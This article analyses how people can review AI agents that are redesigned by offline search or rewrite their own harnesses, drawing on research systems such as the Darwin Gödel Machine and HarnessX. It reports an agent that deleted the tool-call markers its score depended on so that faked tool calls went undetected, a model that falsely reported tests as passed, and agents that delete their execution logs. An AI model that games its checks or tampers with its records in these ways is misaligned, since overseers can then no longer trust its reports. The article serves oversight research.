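# Human review of AI agents: frozen designs from offline search and agents that rewrite themselves in use

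## Where a person can review an agent that changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model calls a tool, such as a database query, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is everything around the model that makes it an agent (prompts, tools, memory and control code). *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as agent = model + harness. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees at each step, which tools it can call, what stays in the model's context when a conversation grows long, and when a task counts as finished.

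Engineers still write most harnesses by hand, but researchers have also built systems that redesign them automatically. This matters for oversight because much of an agent's behaviour comes from its harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that when the same model runs inside different commercial harnesses, its typical failures, such as quitting before it has tested its work or repeating a command that has already failed, depend on the harness's design rather than the model family. If the harness changes after a manager approves an agent, she has therefore not approved the agent that is now running. To keep control, she needs review points, when a person can inspect a change and stop, alter or undo it. Where these points fall depends on how the agent changes.

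### The parts that can change

Take an invented example, a customer-support agent for an online shop. Six parts of it can change:

- the prompt, which includes a paragraph on refunds;
- the rules, such as a check that holds any refund above $100 until a colleague confirms it;
- the tools, here an order lookup, a parcel-tracking lookup and a payment function;
- the memory, where the agent keeps notes on customers and past problems;
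- the core code, which assembles the model's input, runs the tools and ends the conversation;
- the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, which belong to the model and not to the harness.

A rule can be a sentence in the prompt or a check in the code. Shah and Kathrotia point out that safety rules written as plain text are not enforced unless code blocks the forbidden action. If the $100 limit is only in the prompt, a reviewer who reads it learns what the shop wants but little about what the agent will do.

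Weights raise a different difficulty because a reviewer can't read a change to them as a diff, the line-by-line display of additions and removals that software can produce for the other five parts. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that people can inspect and compare instructions, memory records and code directly, but may need further controlled experiments to trace a change in behaviour to a change in weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers of production systems to leave out self-modification of weights. Products seem to follow this advice for now. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found many coding products that retain memory and skills between sessions, fewer that alter the harness more deeply, and none that publicly offered weight updates learned from a user's repository.

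Wei and colleagues also count permissions, approvals and logs among the functions of a harness. An agent that can edit its whole harness could therefore change the controls and records people use to review it, so it must not be able to edit those parts.

### Two ways to change the refund instructions

At first, the shop's refund paragraph reads, "Refund items that customers return within 30 days of the order, and send refunds above $100 to a colleague."

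Under the first arrangement, the shop runs an offline search, an automated process that generates and tests many agent designs before any of them serves users. Staff collect 400 past conversations and mark the right outcome of each. The search generates 150 versions of the harness, runs each one on the conversations, and returns the version with the best score. That version counts the 30 days from delivery instead of from the order. The shop releases it as a frozen artifact, which means it does not change in use and stays the same until the next release.

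Under the second arrangement the agent changes its own harness (or, in principle, its weights) while deployed, and later work runs on the changed version. This is online self-modification, and each change that the agent proposes or makes to itself is a self-edit. Every night the support agent rereads the day's conversations and edits its files:

- On Monday, after complaints about late parcels, it makes the 30 days run from the delivery date in the tracking record.
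- On Tuesday the carrier's website is down, and the agent adds that it should accept the customer's own date whenever it has no tracking record.
- On Wednesday it notices that tracking lookups slow its replies, and removes the lookup from its list of tools.

Frozen designs and self-rewriting agents differ in whether they can still update themselves after deployment. Wei and colleagues apply this test to programs exported by a search, which they count as self-evolving only if the deployment retains an update mechanism.

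The online arrangement can cost less to run. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) built a runtime in which an agent edits its own harness during work, and compared it with the same starting agent without that ability. On a benchmark of requests in everyday apps, both agents passed 96.9% of the tasks kept back from the learning phase, but the self-editing agent cost $0.141 per task and the other cost $0.359. The saving depends on repetition. On one-off quests in an online game, Exo spent $0.28 per quest point, more than the two rival agents at $0.24 and $0.21.

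*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* divides a change into four steps: observing a problem, proposing an edit, adopting it, and reusing it in later work. A proposed edit must pass a gate before it is adopted. A human gate requires a person's approval, while an automatic gate requires the edit to pass tests or checks run by software. In the offline arrangement, the shop adopts all the changes on one day. In the online arrangement, it adopts changes every night, and any review after adoption is of an agent that customers are already talking to.

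### Review points in an offline search

A person can review the goal and test set, the record of the search, the finished artifact, and the case for release.

Before the search begins, a person can review the goal and the test set to see what it will reward. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe such a search by which agents it can represent, how it explores them, and how it scores them. The shop's manager can read the scoring rule and the 400 conversations, but she cannot foresee which designs will score well, and the scores won't reflect situations missing from the set. If no customer in those conversations gives a false delivery date, an agent that guards against one will not score higher for it. Searches also overfit. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted evolution reached the top score on its development tasks but gained almost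 nothing on unfamiliar benchmarks, and more than doubled the text that the model processed per task. Many teams have no such test set to review. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study of production agents in which 75% of the interviewed teams evaluated without benchmark sets.

As it runs, a search can record each design, its score and its lineage (the chain of earlier versions it came from). The loop in *Self-Harness* (2026) merges the edits it accepts and logs the ones it rejects. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), the model that proposes an edit also predicts which tasks will improve and which will suffer a regression (a loss of behaviour that worked before the change), and the next round tests the prediction. Such a record lets a reviewer find out why a line entered the design, but it can be very long. The shop's search would leave 60,000 graded conversations, nearly all from versions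 that no customer will ever use. The manager can read them late, or read only a sample, because nobody is waiting and no refund goes wrong in the meantime.

The finished artifact is the only part of this arrangement that a person can hope to read in full. Hu and colleagues argue for searching over agents written in code partly because code is often readable. But whether a person can read all of it depends on its length. The shop's prompt may run to two pages, while production harnesses span tens of thousands of lines, according to Shah and Kathrotia. A reader also can't tell from the text alone which parts matter in practice. Some searches therefore include software that confirms that new code actually runs, since a useless addition can otherwise pass its tests by luck.

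When the manager decides whether to release the agent, she accepts or rejects all of its edits at once. Shah and Kathrotia recommend freezing the harness before the final test on unfamiliar tasks. This means the test results she sees come from the exact version that customers will get. The results cannot cover what happens after release. If the carrier changes its tracking codes a month later, the frozen agent will keep handling them the old way until someone runs a new search.

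### Review points in an agent that edits itself

The first thing a person can review is the limits on what the agent may edit. Exo keeps the execution history, the credentials and the component that activates new versions in a protected layer, and lets the agent edit everything else, including its strategy for improving itself. Google's *Auto Memory*, the documentation for a feature of the company's command-line agent, describes tighter limits. A background agent drafts changes to memory and skills but cannot directly edit active memory files, settings or credentials. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a product announcement, gives the example of a memory store that a whole organisation shares and agents can only read, alongside stores for single users that agents can also write to. A reviewer can learn from such limits the most damage an edit could do, but not what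 the edits within them are. All three of the support agent's edits could fall within a sensible limit such as "refund wording and lookup tools only".

The next point for review is each diff. Google's feature sends its drafts to an inbox, and a memory change applies only when the user approves it. A diff is short and exact, and it arrives while the reason for it is fresh. But the reviewer does not see the rest of the file or the other files that the change will work with. A long run of harmless diffs also encourages rubber-stamping, or approval without proper scrutiny.

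In many systems, no person reviews the change at this point. By default, Exo's gate checks only that the new code builds, and all three of the support agent's edits would presumably pass. Krentsel and colleagues leave human approval to future versions. Human judgement is also rare in the research literature. Of the 108 methods that *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* annotated, 99 used the results of running code to construct or select their updates, and 5 used human judgements. That count covers published methods for coding agents, so it is weak evidence of how companies supervise agents in service.

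The change log is the stored record of every change, with its time, author and reason. Anthropic's log lets a developer trace a memory to the agent and session that produced it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) goes further and says each retained change should carry its origin, its intended scope and a way to reverse it. With a good log, the shop can find out on Friday that the rule about customers' own dates came from Tuesday's outage. But the reason in the log may be the agent's own account of what it did, and a log doesn't prevent changes. The log must also be protected from the agent. Shah and Kathrotia list the deletion of execution logs among the known failures of self-improving systems, and Exo guards against this by letting its agents add to the history but not overwrite or delete any of it.

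Periodic inspection means reading all of an agent's accumulated files at intervals. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature that tidies agents' memories, shows why this is needed. Agents write memories piecemeal as they work, so over many sessions a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A "dream" reads the old store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, reorganised store. The old store remains untouched, so a person can examine the new one and then use it or throw it away. This review is optional. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can choose between automatic updates and reviewing changes before they land. An inspection shows what the agent now works from, but the reviewer sees any edit already in use only after it has taken effect. Reorganising the store also makes individual changes harder to trace,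 since a diff would mark moved and merged entries along with altered ones.

The last review point is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the agent. It lets a person correct a mistake that reviewers missed at every other point, provided someone has since noticed it and knows which version was sound. Rollback returns the refund paragraph to its old wording, but it does not recover money the agent has already paid out.

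### Reading a change and reading the whole

Together, the support agent's three edits let a customer get a refund at any time by naming a recent delivery date, even though the 30-day limit is still in the prompt. Each edit looks reasonable on its own. Parcels do arrive late, the customer's word is the best evidence when tracking is unavailable, and removing a slow lookup looks like routine maintenance. But once Wednesday's edit removes the lookup, the agent never has a tracking record, so Tuesday's exception applies to every conversation. A reviewer could easily miss this effect because Wednesday's diff does not contain the word "refund".

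Engineers meet the same pattern in real harnesses. Shah and Kathrotia describe a new output filter that removes the error report a new verification step needs to read, and they name patches that "pass alone but fail together" as a warning sign. Wei and colleagues describe temporary workarounds that become standing rules, as Tuesday's did. They also show why tolerating small losses is risky when edits keep coming. If each update may raise the error rate on an older group of tasks by at most ε, then n updates may raise it by up to n × ε. With an allowance of one percentage point and an edit every night, a month of approved edits could raise the error rate by up to 30 points on work the agent once did well. The actual rise may be smaller, since some edits will help the older tasks, but checking each edit only against the version just before it doesn't lower the upper limit.

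A reviewer should read the diff as well as the whole, because deletions are easy to see in a diff and nearly invisible in a finished text. Someone who opens the agent's files and finds a list of tools has no particular reason to notice that one is gone. The two readings catch different errors, and the offline arrangement makes it easier to do both, because the manager can read the frozen version in full and then compare it with the previous release, but that one comparison contains every change the search made. Online, each diff is small, but the whole is never finished, so the reviewer has to keep spending hours rereading it in full for as long as the agent keeps editing.

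### Mixed arrangements

An agent can edit itself before it reaches users. In *Self-Harness*, a model proposes changes to the harness it runs in, inside a search loop with a fixed evaluator. A company could freeze the result and review it like any other release. In Exo's benchmark runs, the agent similarly learned on 50 tasks with feedback and reflection, then worked through 100 held-out tasks with neither.

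A live agent can also stop changing at intervals so that a person can review it. The shop could let the support agent edit a copy of its files all week, read the copy on Friday, and put it into service on Monday as a frozen version. *Agentic Artifact Creation* recommends a similar approach, in which each change is tested in a shadow system before promotion. Other designs apply different rules to different parts of the agent. In *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a continuously running agent helps maintain code for Ascend AI processors. It adds pages to a shared knowledge book at once and marks them as pending human review, but its code changes wait until a maintainer merges them. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about this agent from the label "self-evolving" alone.

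Comparing real systems therefore requires asking, for each part that can change, what a person reads (a diff, a log, the whole state, or only a score) and whether they read it before or after the change takes effect. Who reviews the change also matters, because a maintainer, a customer and a second language model will notice different things. Two other relevant differences are how many hours review takes as edits accumulate and which harmful edits still get through.

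## Two offline searches: Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine are both offline searches. Meta Agent Search uses a single unchanging program to write all the new agents, while each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but only inside a closed test environment. Both store the designs they have tried, though a reviewer can learn more from one store than the other. The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a well-documented case of an agent that reached a perfect score without fixing the fault it was supposed to fix.

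### How Meta Agent Search produces an agent

Hu and colleagues presented Meta Agent Search in 2024. In it, a language model called the meta agent writes other agents in Python. It starts from a framework of fewer than 100 lines, which can query a model and format a prompt. The meta agent only has to add one function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. This function determines how often the agent queries its model, which prompts it uses, and how it combines the replies.

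The search repeats the same steps:

1. An archive holds every design so far with its score. At the start it contains five to seven hand-designed agents, such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer.
2. The meta agent reads the archive and proposes something new. It writes down its reasoning, a name for the design, and the code of the forward function.
3. The meta agent checks its own proposal twice. It asks whether the design is really new, looks for mistakes, and compares the code with a list of common errors.
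4. Software runs the new agent on validation questions, which serve to score the candidates. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and can attempt a repair, up to five times.
5. The new agent and its score go into the archive.

None of these steps needs a person. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They ran 30 rounds on each of four other benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, mathematics, science and a mixture of subjects. The meta agent used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the agents it wrote used the cheaper GPT-3.5. A run cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on the others.

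Before the search starts, a reviewer should check the initial archive as well as the scoring rule. When Hu and colleagues started with an empty archive, the best mathematics agent reached 67.5% instead of 53.4%, while the reading score fell from 79.4 to 73.9. They suspect that the lack of ready-made patterns led the search to explore more widely in mathematics. Their scoring rule counted only correct answers, and they left cost, speed and robustness to future work, so the rule did not favor a simple agent over a complicated one with the same score.

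### Reading a discovered agent

The best ARC agent is about 65 lines long, and a programmer can follow all of it. It asks the model for five candidate solutions and throws away those that fail on every example. It then collects comments on each survivor from four simulated critics, revises each survivor three times, and has the model write a final answer based on the best three. This takes up to 41 model queries per puzzle, compared with one for an agent that simply reasons and answers.

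Close reading of the code also reveals a fault. The agent is meant to remove repetition from the critics' comments before each revision, but the line that does this splits the comments into single words, drops the duplicates, and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The model that revises the solution therefore receives a jumble of words instead of sentences. The agent still got the top score, so a high score doesn't prove that each part of a design works as the code comments describe.

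As printed, another line would stop the program with an error, because it calls an existing object instead of creating a new one. The cause is probably harmless, since Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for publication. But a reviewer at a company would need the exact file that ran in the tests, because a tidied copy can behave differently.

The archive helps to explain where a design came from. Hu and colleagues found that the best agent's feedback mechanism combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, but they had to work this out by comparing designs. Each proposal draws on the whole archive, so an agent has no single parent that software could compare it with to produce a diff. The written reasoning in the archive is the meta agent's own account, and the labels there can be unhelpful. Hu and colleagues replaced one generated name because it was confusing.

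Reviewing only the winner is a safety problem because the search runs every candidate's code before anyone has read it. Hu and colleagues thought the models they used were highly unlikely to write openly malicious code, but warned that the code could still be destructive if a model lacked skill or was poorly aligned. They ran all the generated code in isolated containers, inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour, and included warnings in the code they released. They also argue that explicit workflows make agents easier to control and audit. That is plausible for 65 lines of code, but a reviewer can't tell from those lines what the model will reply to any of the 41 queries.

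### Tests on new questions and new models

The winning agent's validation score is usually too high, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. Suppose 30 agents would each answer 65% of questions correctly in the long run, and the search scores each on 128 questions, as Hu and colleagues did for three of their benchmarks. The standard error of one score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 128), or about 4.2 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the highest of the 30 would be about 74% on average. The real inflation is smaller because all the agents answer the same questions, but a reviewer still needs a test on questions the search didn't use to choose the winner.

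Hu and colleagues held out 800 questions on the same three benchmarks. On these questions, the best discovered agent scored 79.4 in reading, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent, and 53.4% in mathematics, against 39.0%. The gains on mixed subjects (69.6% against 65.9%) and science (34.6% against 31.6%) are within the margins of error. On this evidence, a reviewer could reasonably accept the reading and mathematics agents and ask why the shop or company needs the other two.

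The ARC test was less independent. Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the 60 held-out puzzles, then tested the three best further with other models. Because the ARC scores helped choose those three, they are inflated in the same way as validation scores. The further tests are better evidence for a reviewer. The table shows the percentage of ARC puzzles solved by one hand-designed agent and two discovered ones, with margins of error of roughly 3 to 6 points.

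| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (hand-designed) | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The two discovered agents perform about equally well with GPT-3.5, the model used in the search, but are almost ten points apart with Claude Sonnet. The agent that scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 does no better than Self-Refine when run with Claude Sonnet. Approval of a frozen harness therefore holds only for the model it was tested with. If a company switches to a newer model, it should repeat the tests even if the harness hasn't changed.

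Agents can also lose their advantage over hand-designed ones when the task changes. The best mathematics agent solved 69.5% of the problems in another mathematics benchmark, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On mixed subjects, it scored 62.4%, slightly below the best hand-designed agent.

### How much use repays a search

How often a reviewer sees a new artifact depends partly on how often a new search is worth paying for. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) calculates this for searches of the same type as Meta Agent Search by comparing the price per correct answer of an agent found by search with that of the best agent in the initial hand-designed library.

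Let D be the cost of the search, c the cost of one answer from the searched agent, and p the share of its answers that are correct. Let c₀ and p₀ be the same quantities for the hand-designed agent, which has no search cost. After n questions, the searched agent provides cheaper correct answers if

(D + n × c) / (n × p) < c₀ / p₀.

Rearranged, this gives

n > D / (c₀ × p / p₀ − c).

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself, however much the agent is used. This happens whenever the search raises the cost per answer by at least as large a factor as it raises accuracy. On the reading benchmark, the average score rose 12%, from 64.8 to 72.6, so the search could pay for itself only if the cost per answer rose by less than 12%.

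El and colleagues found a break-even point on only two benchmarks, reading comprehension and mixed subjects, both at about 15,000 questions. On mathematics and science, the agents found by search never recovered their cost. If the break-even point were the same for support conversations, a shop with 500 a day would reach it after a month. A shop with 50 a day would need ten months, and its manager might see only one new design a year.

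Review raises the break-even point because the manager's hours, like the search, are a fixed cost of each new artifact and so belong in D. If her review costs as much as the search, the shop needs twice as many conversations to break even. Cheaper models would not change the break-even point much. If all model prices fall by the same proportion, it stays the same, and if her wages do not fall with them, review becomes a larger share of the total cost.

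These figures come from four benchmarks with three runs each, and they count only the price of correct answers. A wrong refund can cost the shop far more than a few model queries, which could justify a new search much sooner. El and colleagues say their analysis best suits tasks where software can reliably check the answer. An outside change, such as the carrier's new tracking codes, can also force a new search before the old one has recovered its cost.

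The same experiments raise doubts about how much the archive helps the search. El and colleagues compared three versions of the meta agent by the average score of their winning designs on held-out questions. The version that saw all earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search, scored 52.2. The version that saw only the initial library of seven hand-designed agents scored 55.9, and the version that saw the seven best designs so far scored 55.2. Using only the initial library also gives a reviewer the simplest history to follow, because every new design comes directly from the same seven agents.

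A large archive is also a poor source of replacements if the winner fails review. El and colleagues found that the designed agents tended to succeed on the same questions, which suggests that the runner-up often shares the winner's weaknesses. Their results also confirm the need for held-out tests. On mixed subjects, the winners from the version of the search that was given the best seven designs averaged 76.6% on the questions used in the search and 65.8% on new ones.

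### Agents that edit themselves inside a search

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after an older theoretical idea, the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a Gödel machine as a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for AI systems and replace them with tests on programming tasks.

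The search begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite files. In each round, the search program picks a parent agent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent edits a copy of its own code to implement it. The copy, or child, first attempts ten tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive and undergoes further tests.

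A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The search program picks parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and agents with few working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.1. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the search picks it about half as often as the first. Weak versions can therefore become ancestors of the winner. In the main run, the winner's lineage includes two versions that scored worse than their parents.

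Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, close to the 51.0% that a leading human-built open-source agent solved. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

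Self-editing accounted for part of the gain. When the starting agent made all the edits and never changed, the best score was 39.0%, for about $10,000. That cheaper version is also easier to oversee, because a reviewer can examine the editing program once, before the run. In the full version, each new agent may write edits differently from its parent. When Zhang and colleagues kept self-editing but removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, the best score was 23.0%.

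Only 51.3% of the agents in the SWE-bench run kept the basic ability to edit code. The search program discarded the rest, so no users encountered them. An agent that edited itself while in use, without a test before each change took effect, could have broken down after about half of its edits.

The winning agent's improvements are easy to describe. The agent views selected lines instead of whole files, replaces a passage without overwriting the text around it, and makes several attempts before choosing the best. One diff in its lineage makes the agent try again if its solution is empty or changes only test files, up to a total of three attempts. A programmer can judge such a change on its own, and Zhang and colleagues print all the diffs that led to this agent, which take up about fourteen pages.

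No person approved edits during the run. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and did not use any discovered agent in a real development environment. The agents also could not change the parts of the system that choose parents and maintain the archive. Later designs loosen some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a successor called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, so a reviewer can no longer approve that procedure just once. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

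### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to tackle false claims of tool use. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever a tool actually ran. A separate program then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would mean there that the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It earned the first point if the program found no imitation, and could then earn the second if the model actually used tools every time it was called.

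After 150 rounds, agent 114 had a perfect score of 2.0 and agent 96 was second with 1.67, but agent 114 had not solved the problem. Its last edit removed the markers from the records, against explicit instructions. The checking program could then no longer detect imitations, so the false claims could continue without lowering the score.

The agents could not see or change the program that calculated the score, but they could change the records it read. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the program because they found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see how it worked. Hiding it reduced the problem but didn't prevent it. The shop would run the same risk if it counted a conversation as resolved whenever the support agent logged it as resolved. A search could then raise the score by changing when the agent logs conversations as resolved, without helping any more customers.

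The lineage made the deletion easy to find, because Agent 114 was only two edits away from the starting agent and the diff for the second edit shows the markers being removed. But at first the diff looks like routine tidying, with a comment in the new code that reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer would have to know that the score depended on those markers to see why the change mattered.

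Some of the edits that led to agent 96, the honest runner-up, improved the detection of false claims, and others tried removing such claims from the model's text. Zhang and colleagues do not count the removal as cheating. Removing an invented test result would protect a user from reading it, but would not make the model run the test. A reviewer would still need to decide whether the company wanted the false claims removed or the tests run.

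### How far one final review can go

A single review at the end takes little time per design tried. If a reviewer spends an hour on the winner of an 80-round search, that averages 45 seconds per candidate, and she never has to read the half that broke. But this average makes the final review look more efficient than it is. A search keeps whatever scores well, so the more designs it tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a weakness in the score. The reviewer's hour also has to cover everything the winner inherited from its ancestors.

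Reading the finished code of agent 114 would probably not have been enough. The code records tool calls in an orderly format, and the comment beside it mentions text markers but not that the score depended on them. Someone who had written the scoring program might have understood the comment and noticed that the markers were gone. A manager or outside auditor who received only the agent and its score would have had little reason to look. El and colleagues warn more generally that complex systems produced in automated loops are hard to audit before deployment.

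Defenders of a final review can reply that the company can also test the winner on new tasks and inspect its lineage, rather than rely on the artifact alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing one finished agent on 200 new tasks would cost roughly $1,200, or about 5% of the price of the search. Collecting the tasks can cost more than running them if staff must mark the right outcome of every conversation by hand, as in the shop.

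Tests with new tasks or a new model show whether an agent's improvements carry over. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice the starting agent's share, although the search had never used them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model used in the Polyglot search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent from that search solved 33.3% of Polyglot, against 32.0% for the starting agent. They interpret this as a sign that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of 1.3 points is weak support.

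However, new tasks would not have exposed agent 114's fault if the company scored them in the same way, because without the markers the scoring program would have missed false claims on any task. Catching this kind of fault requires a different measurement, such as keeping a tool-call record that the agent's code cannot alter, or having a person compare a sample of the model's claims with what actually ran. People who understand both the agent and the score have to design that second measurement for each new goal.

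Inspecting the lineage takes less reading than inspecting the archive. Agent 114's lineage contained two edits, while the search produced 150 versions. This method requires the search to keep each version's parent and diff, which the Darwin Gödel Machine does and Meta Agent Search cannot do in the same form. Inspection also takes longer as the winner's lineage grows. The $22,000 covers model use but not the time people spent reading.

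Zhang and colleagues had to do some of this reading in their main experiment too. The o1 model that proposed improvements could see SWE-bench's private tests, so it might have put answers in its proposals, and an agent could have stored them in its code. The researchers checked logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The agents' good results on other benchmarks also suggest that it didn't happen, since memorised SWE-bench answers would not help an agent with Polyglot. A company that wanted to save its reviewers this work could keep the private tests from the model that proposes the edits, but the proposals might be less useful.

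## HarnessX and the Self-Healing Harness: edits that pass one by one and fail together

Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine admit almost any working design to their archives. HarnessX and the Self-Healing Harness instead build up an agent edit by edit, and an automatic gate is meant to block any edit that damages what already works. HarnessX does this in an offline search, and the Self-Healing Harness does it on an agent in use. In both, some agents got worse even though every edit had passed the gate.

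### How HarnessX accepts an edit

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of up to 15 rounds. In each round, the agent attempts every task in a fixed set twice. Claude Opus 4.6 then summarizes the records of these attempts, looks for patterns in the failures, and writes candidate edits.

Each candidate comes with a written prediction, which the researchers call a change manifest. It lists the files that change, the tasks that should start to pass, the tasks that might start to fail, and a sign in the records that would show the edit taking effect. For example, on GAIA, a benchmark of factual questions that require web searches and other tools, the agent's usual web tool kept returning empty Wikipedia pages. In round 10, the system added a tool that fetches the text in another way. The manifest listed seven tasks that should improve and none at risk. Five of the seven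 then passed, and the share of solved tasks rose from 74.8% to 79.6%.

A reviewer can check a prediction like this, but the predicted result can occur for the wrong reason. The next round's analysis showed that some newly solved tasks had passed only because their answers exploited regularities in the format the scoring program accepted. A later edit limited the tool to tasks where a second search could confirm the result.

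Before an edit takes effect, the same model acts as a critic and ranks the candidates. A software gate then checks that the manifest is complete and that any new code runs, and it rejects the edit if a previously solved task now fails in both of two tries. Chen and colleagues also built in human approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, but they didn't use it in their experiments. The final harness is static, so a company could still review all of it before release.

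### Six reminders in the telecom test

One of the benchmarks, τ³-Bench, has the agent play a customer-service assistant who must help people while following a company's written policy. Compliance is the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy. In the telecom part, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent's model, HarnessX added a "reminder" rule in six consecutive rounds.

| Rounds | Accepted edits | Predicted improvements that occurred | Compliance at the end |
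|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Three reminders | 32 of 35 | 100% (up from 89.5%) |
| 5 and 6 | Two more reminders | 9 of 10 | 94.7% |
| 7 | A sixth reminder | Not reported | 80.7% |
| 8 and 9 | A structural edit that replaced the reminders | Not reported | 99.1% |

Chen and colleagues blame conflicts between later and earlier reminders. For instance, the online shop's support agent might have one reminder to confirm every detail with the customer before a refund, and a later one to settle each refund in a single reply. Each is sensible on its own, but the agent can't follow both.

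The predictions remained accurate while compliance fell because their score covers only the tasks that an edit should improve. An edit can fix all of those tasks and still damage others. In round 7, the critic pointed out that all five earlier edits were of the same type, but it approved the sixth because the predictions had been accurate and the system had recorded no regressions.

### How small losses get past a pass-or-fail test

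HarnessX counts a task as solved if either of two tries succeeds. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the agent passes the task with probability

1 − (1 − p)².

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes a task if either of two tries succeeds, and succeeds on 90% of single tries at each task. It will pass about 99. Then six edits each lower the single-try rate by five percentage points. The first edit lowers the number of passes by 1.25 on average, which is indistinguishable from bad luck, while the sixth lowers it by 3.75. After all six, the agent still passes about 84 tasks, but only 60% of its single tries succeed. A customer usually gets just one try, so her chance of success has fallen by 30 percentage points, while the test shows a drop of only 15.

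A stricter gate would not solve this on its own. The telecom percentages are consistent with a set of 114 tasks. Even if an edit changes nothing, an agent that succeeds on 90% of single tries has a 68% chance of failing both tries on at least one of those tasks. A gate that rejected edits over a single lost task would therefore block about two-thirds of harmless edits.

Perhaps for this reason, the published settings of HarnessX include a noise threshold: the system ignores single-round changes of up to 5% in the number of passed tasks. This seems to conflict with the description of the gate, in which one lost task is enough for rejection. The threshold might explain why the system recorded no regressions before round 7, although compliance had already dropped from 100% to 94.7%. That is a loss of six tasks in 114, which could have stayed within the threshold if it was spread over two rounds.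 Chen and colleagues attribute the missed decline to losses too small to turn a pass into a fail, but a comparison of rounds 4 and 6 could have shown that some passes had already turned into fails.

A better test would count every try and compare each new version with both the previous version and a fixed earlier one. In the example with 100 tasks, it would show a large drop in successful tries, from about 180 of 200 to about 120.

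### One harness for every task, or several

Small losses did more damage on GAIA. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, a single harness solved 76 of the 103 questions (73.8%) in round 4, no more than at the start, and only 51 (49.5%) at the end of the 15 rounds. Chen and colleagues put the margin of error at 8.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain the drop. On a sample of 55 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved 63.6% in round 3 but only 50.9% by round 5.

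A company could still release the version from the best round, but if the agent had been editing itself in service, users would have had the 49.5% version.

To address this, the researchers keep separate variants of the harness for different groups of tasks. When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the system creates a new variant with the edit and leaves the old one unchanged. It sends each task to the variant that has done best on similar tasks, and it tests each edit only on the tasks handled by the variant being edited. On GAIA, the system with separate variants reached 87.4% in round 14 and finished at that score. It also processed a quarter less text than the single harness because each test covered fewer tasks.

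The advantage may be smaller on new questions. Chen and colleagues developed and scored the variants on the same 103 questions, and after release every unfamiliar task goes to the variant with the highest overall score. Reviewers also have more to read when there are several variants. The shop's manager might find separate refund and delivery variants easier to understand than one harness that handles everything, but she would have to check both, as well as the rule that assigns conversations to them. If that rule sent a refund request to the delivery variant, the customer would get an agent with the wrong instructions.

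### A gate for rules written during use

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to build a gate like HarnessX's for an agent that changes itself while it works. The agent can add rules to its own instructions, and separate software decides which rules stay.

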